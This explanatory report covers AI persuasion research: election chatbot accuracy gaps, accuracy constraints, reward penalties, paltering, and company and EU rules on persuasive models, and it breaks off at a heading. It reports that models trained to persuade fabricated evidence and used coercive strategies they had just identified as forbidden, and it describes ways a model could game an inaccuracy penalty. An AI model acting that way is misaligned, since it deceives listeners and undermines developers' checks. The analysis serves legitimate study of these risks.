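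The comparison between the standard and constrained models is less reliable than the comparisons within each experiment, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately. The constrained model's participants were about 11 years younger on average. Still, arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, so the new participants were not simply harder to persuade. It is even less clear which change to the prompt caused the difference, because the researchers removed the permission to invent evidence and added the demand for accuracy at the same time.

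The instruction to be accurate made the model less persuasive even when it did argue for the theory, although the number of relevant claims per conversation hardly changed (12.6 before and 12.0 after, averaged over both directions). This suggests that invented evidence helps persuade people when the conclusion is false. But the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations in favor of a theory raised belief by 11.5 points, almost exactly its overall average, so the instruction may have weakened the arguments in some other way, for instance by making the model add more qualifications.

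### False conclusions and contested policies

Requiring a model to make only accurate claims reduces its persuasiveness most when it argues for a false conclusion. Nearly all the accurate evidence about the Moon landings shows that they happened, so a model arguing that they were faked has few true facts to use, and adding more true facts tends to undermine its case.

A cap on private rents may both hold down rents for existing tenants and reduce the number of homes for rent, so a model arguing either side can fill a conversation with accurate claims. Part of the disagreement is also about whose interests matter more, which fact-checking can't settle. We should therefore expect a model restricted to accurate claims to lose less persuasiveness on a contested policy like this than on a question that facts can settle.

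The disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr partly supports this. GPT-5.6 Terra was highly persuasive on British policy issues, and 95.7% of its 12,681 claims counted as accurate, even though its prompt did not mention accuracy. More than half of the claims that failed the test scored exactly 50, so only about 2% of all claims scored below 50. With the same prompt, only 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had counted as accurate.

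So a model can be both highly accurate and highly persuasive about policy, at least on issues where people are easy to persuade. But the experiment didn't compare GPT-5.6 Terra with a less accurate version of the model, which might have persuaded even more people. To measure how much a restriction to accurate claims reduces persuasion, researchers would have to assign that restriction at random to models arguing both sides of the same policies.

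### Instructions, checks and refusals

Instructing a model to be factual is the easiest constraint to apply, and it worked fairly well on GPT-4o. It is not reliable, though, since the election chatbots of Lin and colleagues made inaccurate claims despite such instructions.

Training for persuasion can also weaken the effect of an instruction. In the simulated trials by Wei and colleagues, the basic prompt told the prosecutor to "be honest about what you present", but fabrication still rose during training. A longer prompt that defined the permitted and forbidden strategies reduced forbidden ones by 6% and 14% in the two models before training, but most of this reduction disappeared as training continued. The models sometimes listed the forbidden strategies correctly in their written reasoning, then used them in the argument that immediately followed.

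A developer could instead have a separate program check every claim before it reaches the listener. Suppose 62 of every 100 claims in a model's drafts are true, and the checker blocks 90% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. About 56 true claims and 4 false ones get through, so accuracy rises from 62% to 94%.

How much persuasiveness a model loses depends on whether it can replace the blocked claims. If it makes 25 claims and the checker deletes the 38% that are false, about 15 or 16 remain. The earlier estimate from the slowed-down models was 2.6 points per doubling of claims, so this would reduce the persuasive effect by about 1.8 points. If the model can replace the deleted claims with equally persuasive true ones, the loss could be close to zero.

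The checker has to be able to block a reply, because a model that recognizes falsehoods may still use them. Wei and colleagues trained their models further to spot fabricated evidence. The models became almost perfect at this when asked directly, but they used about as many dishonest and coercive strategies in their arguments as before.

Having a model refuse to argue for certain conclusions avoids the need to check its individual claims. This can work for conspiracy theories, as GPT-5.2 shows. For policies, it is harder to decide what a model should refuse to argue for, and small changes in wording can change whether it refuses. Before their main experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that GPT-5.6 Terra declined in 5 of 10 trials to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". When they changed the wording to say that some of these people "may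 pay more tax", it argued for the policy in all 10. Such refusals can also stop a model from defending positions that it could defend truthfully.

### A penalty for inaccuracy

Developers can also build the constraint into training. A model trained only to persuade receives a reward equal to the change in the listener's opinion. Subtracting a penalty gives:

reward = change in opinion − λ × number of inaccurate claims

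The weight λ (lambda) is the number of points of opinion change subtracted from the model's score for each inaccurate claim. Suppose that each claim, true or false, moves a tenant's opinion by 0.30 points, and that the model has only six true facts about rents. A reply with those six facts scores 6 × 0.30 = 1.8. Adding two invented figures raises the change in opinion to 2.4 but subtracts 2λ from the score.

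The reply with the invented figures scores 2.2 at λ = 0.1, so training still favors it, but 1.4 at λ = 0.5, where training favors the honest reply. The break-even weight is 0.30, the same amount that a false claim adds to the score before the penalty. If the model has an equally persuasive true claim available, any weight above zero makes training favor the true claim.

With a very large weight, the model may learn to avoid obscure but correct facts, or to avoid facts altogether, because every checker makes mistakes and each wrongly flagged claim would carry a heavy penalty. The model could also exploit a penalty based on the share of inaccurate claims. It could keep its two false figures and add a dozen trivial true ones, which would cut the share from 25% to 10%.

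Wei and colleagues tested a penalty of this type. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, their reward was:

reward = change in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of dishonest or coercive strategies

They measured belief from 0 to 1, so the penalty for each strategy was equivalent to 30 percentage points of belief. The penalty applied once for each kind of strategy used, from a list of 11, rather than to each claim. A model that had already fabricated one piece of evidence could therefore fabricate more in the same case without a further penalty.

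With the penalty, training increased the shift in the juror's belief by only 27% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger one, compared with 76% and 132% without it. When the models first learned to imitate 614 arguments by GPT-5.4-mini that contained none of the forbidden strategies, the increases were 31% and 49%, and the models used fewer forbidden strategies than with the penalty alone. The examples seem to have helped the models find honest arguments that were persuasive.

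The language model that played the juror also judged which strategies the prosecutor had used, so any mistakes in those judgments would make a penalty less reliable.

### Misleading with true claims

None of these methods stops a model from choosing which facts to present. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes paltering, which is actively using true statements to give a false impression, from lying and from passively leaving something out. Suppose the tenant asks whether a rent cap would leave fewer homes to rent. A model that replies "The city has more homes than it had ten years ago" is paltering if the number of rental homes has fallen since the cap began.

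GPT-4o could still raise belief in conspiracy theories when it was restricted to accurate claims. Costello and colleagues think it could do this by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or putting two true statements side by side so that they seemed connected. Even without the restriction, most of its claims in favor of the theories were accurate.

Economists have studied how much a persuader can influence decisions without saying anything false. In the best-known example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted faces a judge who wants the correct verdict. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result honestly.

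With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30%. The prosecutor does better with one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and also does so for 3 in 7 of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | Convict all 60 |
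| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | Acquit all 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is 30 ÷ 60 = 50%, just enough to convict. If q is the share of innocent defendants whom the investigation wrongly implicates, the judge convicts as long as:

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × q) ≥ 0.5

This holds up to q = 3/7. With any higher value, the judge would stop trusting the result and acquit everyone.

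The prosecutor has doubled convictions from 30 to 60 without lying or hiding anything. The judge reaches the correct verdict in 70 cases out of 100, no more than if the judge had acquitted everyone without an investigation. True, fully reported information can therefore be highly persuasive without improving the listener's decisions.

### Where the example does not fit chatbots

Unlike the prosecutor, who commits to the investigation before its result is known, a chatbot can look at everything it has on rent caps, wait to hear what worries the tenant, and then pick the facts that help. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) uses the same prosecutor example to show that commitment is valuable to the prosecutor. Without it, the prosecutor could announce any result and would always announce guilt, so a rational judge would ignore the announcement.

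The judge also knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but people rarely see a chatbot's instructions. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants the instructions, the persuasive effect fell by about half. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) studies the more realistic case of a judge who must infer the prosecutor's methods from a sample of past cases. A voter who talks with a campaign's chatbot only once has almost no sample to infer from.

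Finally, the judge shares the prosecutor's starting beliefs and updates them perfectly. In the example, this keeps the judge's average belief in guilt at 30%, because 60% of cases end at a 50% probability of guilt and 40% end at zero. The prosecutor changes verdicts without changing that average. Real listeners are easier to move. In the first conspiracy experiment, people's belief rose by 13.6 points or fell by 12.1, depending on which side the model was assigned. Listeners who properly allowed for a one-sided source might move toward the truth if they started out mistaken, but they should not move so far in both directions.

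These differences mostly favor the chatbot. A real tenant may not notice that the model left out the supply of homes, whereas a rational tenant who knew that it supported the cap would notice and suspect bad news. The 60% in the example is therefore neither a forecast nor an upper limit for what a truthful chatbot could achieve.

Cheng and You built on this theory when they trained a small model to persuade simulated listeners. They describe persuasion as choosing what to reveal without deceiving anyone, but their reward measured only how much the listener's opinion shifted, so it did not enforce the honest reporting that the theory assumes.

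A reward could discourage selective truth more directly by penalizing false beliefs instead of false claims. Researchers would test the listener's factual beliefs after a conversation and subtract a penalty for each one that the conversation had made less accurate. The model would then lose as much reward for using true claims to mislead a listener about the supply of homes as for lying about it. However, someone has to choose which beliefs to test, and the two sides of a contested policy will disagree about which facts a listener most needs to know.

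## Accuracy when arguing for the right and for the left

In all three of their election experiments, Lin and colleagues found that the chatbot arguing for the right-leaning candidate was less accurate than the one arguing for the left-leaning candidate. With the standard instructions, this partisan accuracy gap averaged about 22 points on the 0–100 accuracy scale in the United States, 6 in Poland and 2 in Canada. The scores come from a Perplexity model that rated whole passages, so they are not percentages of true claims.

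Chatbots arguing for the right were less accurate each time, but the American gap was about ten times the Canadian one. Some summaries obscure this difference in size. Vargiu and Nai write that right-leaning chatbots were "substantially more inaccurate" across countries, which poorly describes a 2-point gap. Rand said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that these chatbots made "way more inaccurate claims", though he singled out the pro-Trump one.

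### The American gap, message by message

The supplement to the study reports a regression that predicts the accuracy of each message in the American experiment. Leaving out the terms for the topic of the conversation, it is:

accuracy = 70.7 − 17.3 × condition + 5.6 × turn + 4.3 × condition × turn

Here "turn" is 0 for the chatbot's first message and 3 for its fourth. The −17.3 is half the gap between the two chatbots in the first message, because the researchers standardized the condition. They started with a variable that is 0 for the pro-Harris chatbot and 1 for the pro-Trump one, subtracted its average and divided by its standard deviation. With two groups of equal size, both are 0.5, so the values become (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1 and (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 1. Going from one chatbot to the other is therefore a step of 2, and the gap is 2 × 17.3, or about 35 points.

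The last term shows how the gap changed. It narrowed by 2 × 4.3, or about 9 points, with each message.

| Message | Pro-Harris chatbot | Pro-Trump chatbot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88.0 | 53.4 | 34.6 |
| Second | 89.2 | 63.3 | 25.9 |
| Third | 90.5 | 73.2 | 17.2 |
| Fourth | 91.7 | 83.1 | 8.5 |

The four gaps average 21.6 points, close to the 22.5 that Lin and colleagues report for the whole experiment. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the pro-Trump chatbot gained about 10 points per message, while the pro-Harris chatbot had little room to improve.

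The table is based on the assumption that accuracy changed by the same amount at every step, which is probably not quite right. Elsewhere in the supplement, the average score for the first message is 66, not 70.7. The lower figure may come from a smaller sample of conversations, or the first messages may have been less accurate than a straight-line estimate.

Half the participants discussed a policy with the chatbot, and half discussed the candidates' personal qualities. Adding the omitted terms back to the regression gives the first-message gap for each kind of conversation.

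| Topic | Pro-Harris chatbot | Pro-Trump chatbot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 90.4 | 59.2 | 31.2 |
| Personal qualities | 85.6 | 47.7 | 37.9 |

The gap was wider when the chatbots argued about character, but most of it remained when they argued about policy.

### Other models and a ballot measure

The American chatbots combined GPT-4o with a Perplexity model. To test whether other models showed the same gap, Lin and colleagues had twelve of them write a first reply to each of 400 participants' opening texts, 100 for each combination of candidate and topic. The models included GPT-4o on its own, Grok-2, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama. Replies in favor of Trump scored 48.7 points lower on accuracy than replies in favor of Harris (95% interval 44.9 to 52.5), a larger gap than in the experiment.

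Overall accuracy also varied, from 38 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to 62 for a Qwen model with 72 billion. GPT-4o alone scored 54, compared with 66 for the experiment's combined system. Adding the Perplexity model probably made the chatbot more accurate. But a Perplexity model also rated accuracy, and it may have given higher scores to text based on search results like its own.

The Canadian and Polish experiments randomly assigned people to different models. The table shows the scores with the standard instructions.

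| Election | Model | Left-leaning candidate | Right-leaning candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | GPT | 82.4 | 79.5 | 2.9 |
| Canada | DeepSeek | 79.7 | 77.5 | 2.2 |
| Canada | Llama | 83.1 | 81.7 | 1.4 |
| Poland | GPT | 82.9 | 75.3 | 7.6 |
| Poland | DeepSeek | 80.4 | 75.4 | 5.0 |

The chatbot arguing for the right-leaning candidate scored lower on accuracy in every row. In Canada, the size of this gap did not clearly differ between models. In Poland, DeepSeek's gap was smaller than GPT's, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

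Chatbots arguing for and against the Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs were about equally accurate. The median accuracy score was 90, and the two sides differed by about 1 point, with an interval that includes zero. So arguing for one side does not always make a model less accurate than arguing for the other. This is weak evidence about partisan issues, though, because legalizing psychedelics does not divide the left from the right as sharply as taxes or immigration do.

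All these accuracy analyses were exploratory. Rand told *Nature*'s referees that the team had labeled them post hoc, and therefore less certain than the analyses it had planned in advance. This matters little for the American gap, which is far too large to be due to chance, but more for small differences such as the one between DeepSeek and GPT in Poland.

### The candidates' records

The accuracy gap may depend on who the candidates are. A chatbot that has to argue for Trump's honesty must deal with a long public record of false statements, and a rating model with web search will easily find articles about it. The gap was wider in conversations about personal qualities, which supports this explanation. So does the check on the twelve other models, where the accuracy of pro-Trump replies dropped by an additional 9.3 points when the topic was character.

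The small gap in Canada also suggests that models aren't bad at arguing for the right in general. If they were, a chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre should have been much less accurate than one arguing for Mark Carney, but it was only 2 points less accurate.

Three elections are also very few for a conclusion about left and right. Thousands of messages can give a precise estimate of the difference in accuracy between the Carney and Poilievre chatbots, but they don't add more candidates to the comparison. If chance determined which side was less accurate in each country, all three gaps would favor the left one time in eight (0.5³ = 0.125). The twelve extra models don't add another election, because they all argued about Trump and Harris.

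Still, a candidate's character can't be the whole explanation for the American gap, since it was 31 points when the conversation was about policy.

### The text that models learn from

Models learn to argue partly from arguments that people have written. If the text in favor of right-leaning candidates contains more falsehoods, a model that imitates it will repeat them. Vargiu and Nai similarly write that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what models "know".

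Research on social media gives this explanation some support. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 American election. Users who favored Trump shared far more links to low-quality news sites than users who favored Joe Biden. The difference remained when the researchers judged the quality of a site by the ratings of politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or of Republicans alone. They found similar patterns in seven other datasets, which covered 16 countries. (Rand and Gordon Pennycook worked on both this study and the election experiments.)

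Mosleh and colleagues studied the links people share, which are only a small part of a model's training text. That text also includes books, newspapers and party platforms, and developers filter out much of the worst material. Nobody has shown that training a model on more accurate right-leaning text would narrow the accuracy gap, though researchers could test this with a small open model.

This explanation also doesn't easily account for the narrowing of the American gap. The gap fell from 35 points in the model's first message to 9 in its fourth, although the model's training hadn't changed, so something about the messages must have. For example, the opening message may have made a broad case for Trump, while later ones answered narrower questions that were easier to answer accurately.

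### Truthfulness and political leaning

A model's political leaning could affect how accurately it argues for each side. If training has made it favor left-leaning positions, it may give the best arguments for them but weak or invented ones for right-leaning positions.

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score text, to score true statements higher than false ones, using data on subjects such as science and everyday facts. They then had the models score pairs of political statements on the same topic, one from the left and one from the right. The models tended to score the left-leaning statement higher, although their training was meant to teach them only about truth. Existing reward models trained on people's preferences had a similar leaning, which was stronger in larger models.

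This result may come from political content in the training data that is hard to notice, or from some feature of wording that true statements share with left-leaning ones. Left-leaning positions may also agree more often with the established facts on certain subjects. The leaning was strong on climate and labor unions but weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty, so a general preference for one side doesn't describe it well.

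This research is more relevant to the model that rated the chatbots than to the chatbots themselves, because a reward model scores statements that someone else has written. If training for truthfulness can make a reward model score left-leaning opinions higher, a model used as a fact-checker might do the same. The research doesn't directly explain why the pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate, since the chatbots had to write their own statements.

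### Whether the rating model was biased

The ratings that Lin and colleagues published give some reason for concern. One pro-Trump passage, which scored 20, said that school choice was meant to create competition and improve education, and told the story of a Las Vegas mother whose son had used a voucher. The reason the rating model gave was that the passage left out the criticism that such policies take money from public schools. Its explanation did not identify a false statement.

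A pro-Harris passage about the Affordable Care Act was also one-sided. It compared the law to a carefully woven safety net and warned that Trump's position would leave many people without protection. The rating model still scored the passage 90, with the explanation that its emotional appeals did not "significantly alter the factual content".

Speculation was also scored unequally. A statement that Trump's emphasis on growth "could translate" into support for cleaner technology scored 20, because his record gave no sign of it. A passage on how a woman might perform as president scored 100, and the explanation gave its speculative tone as a reason not to mark it down. However, that passage cited survey figures, so the two cases are not perfectly matched.

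In other examples, the rating model marked down the pro-Harris chatbot. It gave 25 to a passage that praised her "unwavering commitment" on issues such as healthcare, because she had changed some of her positions. Researchers chose these examples for publication, so they don't show how often either side lost points for slant.

The rating model's bias would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. Suppose the two chatbots' first messages were equally accurate and deserved an average score of 88. To bring the pro-Trump average down to 53, the model would have had to wrongly give a zero to about 40% of the pro-Trump messages (35 ÷ 88), or take 35 points off every one. A much smaller bias could explain the entire gap in Canada.

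The gap also narrowed, from 35 points in the first message to about 9 in the fourth. If the rating model took the same number of points off every pro-Trump message, that penalty could explain at most about 9 of the 35 points. But the penalty may have been larger for opening messages, if they contained more general praise and so lost more points for being subjective.

Changing the chatbots' instructions gave mixed evidence about the cause of the gap. In Canada, the gap grew from 2.2 to 7.2 points when the researchers told the chatbots not to use facts. A gap caused by false facts should have shrunk, so something else in those messages probably affected the rating model's scores. But in Poland, the same instruction changed the gap only from 6.3 to 5.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The Polish gap widened most, to 11.7 points, when the chatbots did not personalize their arguments,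 and none of the explanations here predicts that.

To better separate falsehood from slant, researchers could extract the individual claims from the American messages, remove any sign of which candidate each claim supported, and have fact-checkers from both parties rate them. If the accuracy gap remained about as large, slant in the messages could not be the reason.

### The crowd of Democrats and Republicans

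Lin and colleagues tested for political bias in another way. They recruited 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans to read statements by the American chatbots alongside the Perplexity model's evaluations, and to rate their agreement with each evaluation from 1 to 6. They chose 80 pairs of statements and evaluations to be representative, and about 20 people rated each pair.

The average for each of the 80 evaluations was above the midpoint of 3.5. These averages ranged from 3.63 to 5.46, with an overall average of 4.37. The researchers conclude that bias in the ratings can't explain why the pro-Trump chatbot was, in their words, "much more dishonest".

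The result is evidence against the most serious kind of bias. If the evaluations had been plainly absurd or unfair to Trump, many Republicans would have rejected them, and at least some of the 80 would probably have averaged below the midpoint.

But the participants did not have to judge a statement's accuracy before they saw the model's evaluation, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have reached the same evaluation independently. Someone who reads that a passage about school vouchers scored 20 because it ignored the drawbacks may find that reasonable, and might have found a score of 70 with a different explanation just as reasonable. The experiments on persuasion show that people readily accept fluent, factual arguments from a language model, and an evaluation with reasons attached is that kind of argument.

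The averages can also hide a partisan divide. With equal numbers from each party, an average of 4.37 could mean that both parties averaged 4.37, or that Democrats averaged 5.4 and Republicans 3.34, which is just on the side of disagreement. With an average of 3.63, a smaller gap between the parties would be enough to put one of them on that side.

Mosleh and colleagues used a stronger design in their research on news sites. They had ordinary people judge the sites' quality and checked that the result held with Republican judges alone. The same method would work for the chatbots' statements. If Republicans who had not seen the model's scores also rated the pro-Trump statements as less accurate, it would be very hard to blame the gap on a biased rating model.

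The word "dishonest" is also a problem because it implies an intention to deceive. The researchers did not try to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a statement was false.

### Issues as well as candidates

Even the policy conversations in the election experiments were about candidates, because a chatbot that discussed taxes had to defend one candidate's tax plans and record. These conversations therefore can't show whether a model is also less accurate when it argues for lower taxes without mentioning any politician.

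The British experiments are better suited to this question because they covered liberal and conservative positions on issues rather than candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues' data can be used to compare the share of accurate claims for the two kinds of position with the same model and prompt.

Such a comparison could still mislead, because the liberal and conservative stances were not always opposite answers to the same question. GPT-4o wrote many of them, and it might have given one side positions that are harder to defend. The cleanest test would have models argue both for and against each policy, such as a cap on private rents, and compare how accurate the two sides' arguments are. It would also need many policies, for the same reason that three pairs of candidates are too few.

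Newer models may have a smaller accuracy gap between left and right on policy issues. In the 2026 disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 95.7% of the claims that GPT-5.6 Terra made about British policies counted as accurate. If half of its claims supported left-leaning positions and half supported right-leaning ones, the gap could be at most 8.6 percentage points (2 × 4.3), even if every inaccurate claim came from the same side. This figure isn't directly comparable with the American gap, which was based on ratings of whole passages, but it suggests that a large partisan gap is not inevitable when a model argues about policy.

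### Whether the less accurate side persuaded less

In the United States, the pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate than the pro-Harris chatbot and, by one measure, somewhat less persuasive. According to AIhub, it moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump, while the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris.

The pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots differed less on other outcomes. The share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.13 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.41 after a conversation with the pro-Trump one. The published intervals imply a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way for this 0.7-point difference, so it could easily be due to chance. Each chatbot also made its own candidate's supporters more likely to vote, by 2.37 points for Harris supporters and 2.64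 for Trump supporters.

The two Canadian chatbots were about equally persuasive. Support for Carney rose by 4.99 percentage points after conversations with the pro-Carney chatbot, and support for Poilievre rose by 4.83 points after conversations with the pro-Poilievre one. Both figures are apparently averages over the versions with and without facts. These American and Canadian figures for votes and turnout are before-and-after changes, so they are useful mainly for comparing the two chatbots in each country.

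The less accurate advocacy was therefore at most slightly less persuasive. Inaccuracy may not explain even that difference, because Americans probably had less left to learn about Trump than about Harris.

Telling people that a model is politically biased seems to have a clearer effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Some of them first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. The conversation corrected their beliefs 28% less than it did for people who had read a neutral message. The warning also lowered their trust in AI. Publicity about partisan bias in chatbots could therefore also make people less willing to accept accurate information from them.

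## What developers and governments allow

A campaign that wants a persuasive chatbot can use a company's model over the internet, or download an open model and run it on its own computers. The company can set terms of use and cut off anyone who breaks them. With an open model, the campaign has to follow only the model's license and the law.

To compare the rules in force in December 2026, it helps to ask whether each rule covers training or only use, whether it applies only to false claims, whether it covers arguments that use true but selective facts, and whether it applies to open models.

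### OpenAI's ban on campaigning

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on November 20 prohibits political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and efforts to discourage people from voting. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to summarize polls or draft a speech that a person will give, but it may not use OpenAI's models to write campaign emails in bulk, decide which voter gets which message, or run a chatbot that talks with the public.

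A campaign chatbot that advocated for a candidate would break OpenAI's ban even if it made only accurate claims and presented both sides' best evidence. OpenAI says it imposed the ban to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

The definition leaves out policies that are not on a ballot. A chatbot arguing for a cap on private rents would be campaigning if voters were about to vote on the cap in a referendum. If parliament were deciding, the chatbot might count as lobbying, which OpenAI also bans but does not define in the same article. Much of the persuasion in the British experiments would be hard to classify under these rules because it concerned general policy positions. OpenAI also bans using its services to manipulate or deceive people on any subject, but does not explain when a one-sided argument becomes manipulation.

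OpenAI has a stricter aim for ChatGPT's own behavior. According to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), it designs the model not to nudge users in a particular direction by concealing relevant facts or viewpoints. That would rule out giving a tenant five true statistics about a rent cap while leaving out the fall in the number of homes to rent. But this aim describes how ChatGPT should behave by default, and Hackenburg and colleagues got earlier OpenAI models to argue for one side by telling them to.

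### Persuasion in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which dangerous capabilities to test for and what safeguards a model needs before release. Persuasion used to be one of those capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached "medium" risk when OpenAI decided to stop evaluating persuasion specifically.

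The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of severe risk, and persuasion is not among them. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), its limits on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators rather than as a core risk.

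The change matters because a model can become more persuasive without anyone breaking a rule, as GPT-4o probably did through ordinary training. A ban on campaigning limits what customers do with such a model, but OpenAI doesn't learn from the ban how persuasive the model has become.

OpenAI's framework may change again. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still linked to the April 2025 update.

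### Anthropic's rules on deception

Anthropic's earlier usage policy had a broader ban than OpenAI's. It prohibited promoting any political candidate, party, issue or position, which would have included a rent cap. Users complained that this also blocked policy research and political writing, so in 2025 Anthropic replaced the ban with limits on deception, election disruption and voter targeting.

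The version of Anthropic's usage policy in force since November 12, 2026, is more permissive about targeting. It no longer includes the rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes a new section on deceptive campaigns that gathers rules previously scattered across the policy. Anthropic wrote the section after finding that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms were using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

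Four of the rules in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* matter most for a persuasive chatbot:

- Nobody may use Claude to spread false or misleading information about candidates, parties or policies.
- Nobody may hide who is sponsoring a message meant to influence public opinion.
- Nobody may build a product that distorts behavior through manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair decision-making.
- A chatbot that talks with the public must disclose that it is an AI.

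None of these rules prohibits advocacy itself. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests, and includes creating campaign content among the legitimate ones. So a campaign could apparently use Claude to argue for its candidate in conversations with voters, as long as it disclosed that they were talking to an AI and who sponsored it, and did not mislead anyone.

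Anthropic's rule covers more than false statements because it includes the word "misleading". The rule could cover the five true statistics about the rent cap if they gave a tenant the wrong idea of her chances of finding a home. But the policy doesn't specify how much a one-sided argument may leave out.

Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI may not make it much less persuasive, since participants in the large British and election experiments knew they were talking to an AI and were still persuaded. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice did make the model less persuasive, but it also described the model's aim and instructions, which Anthropic does not require campaigns to disclose.

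Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found requests that broke the company's election rules in about 0.002% of conversations. If that is a share of the whole sample, it comes to about five conversations. The figure would not include a campaign that used Claude truthfully, because that would not break the rules. The accompanying usage figures are for Claude.ai, the consumer app, but a campaign would more likely build a chatbot through Anthropic's service for developers.

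Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American Claude.ai conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in the earlier sample. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Lin and colleagues' chatbots also had their largest effects when discussing a little-known ballot measure, so a model's answers to these requests may matter more than its answers about a presidential race.

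### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a capability to test for, as OpenAI once did with persuasion. In September 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. It depends on what a model can do, so it can apply whether the ability comes from training or from a prompt, and whether the arguments are true or false. The threshold is high, and a model that moved opinions on rent control by 10 points would probably not reach it. The framework covers only Google's models.

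Researchers and campaigns can download Meta's Llama models, and the license for Llama 3.1 allows them to retrain the model. Meta's acceptable use policy does not prohibit campaigning, but it does prohibit promoting disinformation and presenting the model's output as written by a human. These terms also apply to retrained versions, although Meta cannot see conversations on other people's computers. A campaign could avoid these terms by using Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose Apache 2.0 license does not restrict what people use it for.

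### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Under Article 5, a system breaks the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behavior materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. It leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
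4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers selling, deploying and using such a system, but not training one that nobody uses. It also applies to open models. A system can fall under the ban without making false claims, because manipulative techniques also count, but European Commission guidelines treat ordinary lawful persuasion as outside the ban.

A chatbot that gives a tenant accurate but one-sided facts about a rent cap would probably not meet the conditions. Even if it impaired her judgment, changing her vote may not count as significant harm. The case for meeting them would be stronger if the chatbot deliberately misled her into believing that her landlord could no longer evict her, and she lost her home after ignoring a valid eviction notice.

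The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess four named risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The code's description of this risk includes persuasion and personalized targeting as well as deception, so it can cover true arguments. Signatories also agree to reduce the risk, but the code does not ban persuasive models.

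OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The code may partly restore what OpenAI removed from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the code and a California law on frontier AI.

The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies six operations by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. For the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

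6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

That is about 14 times below the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, is above it.

### The United States

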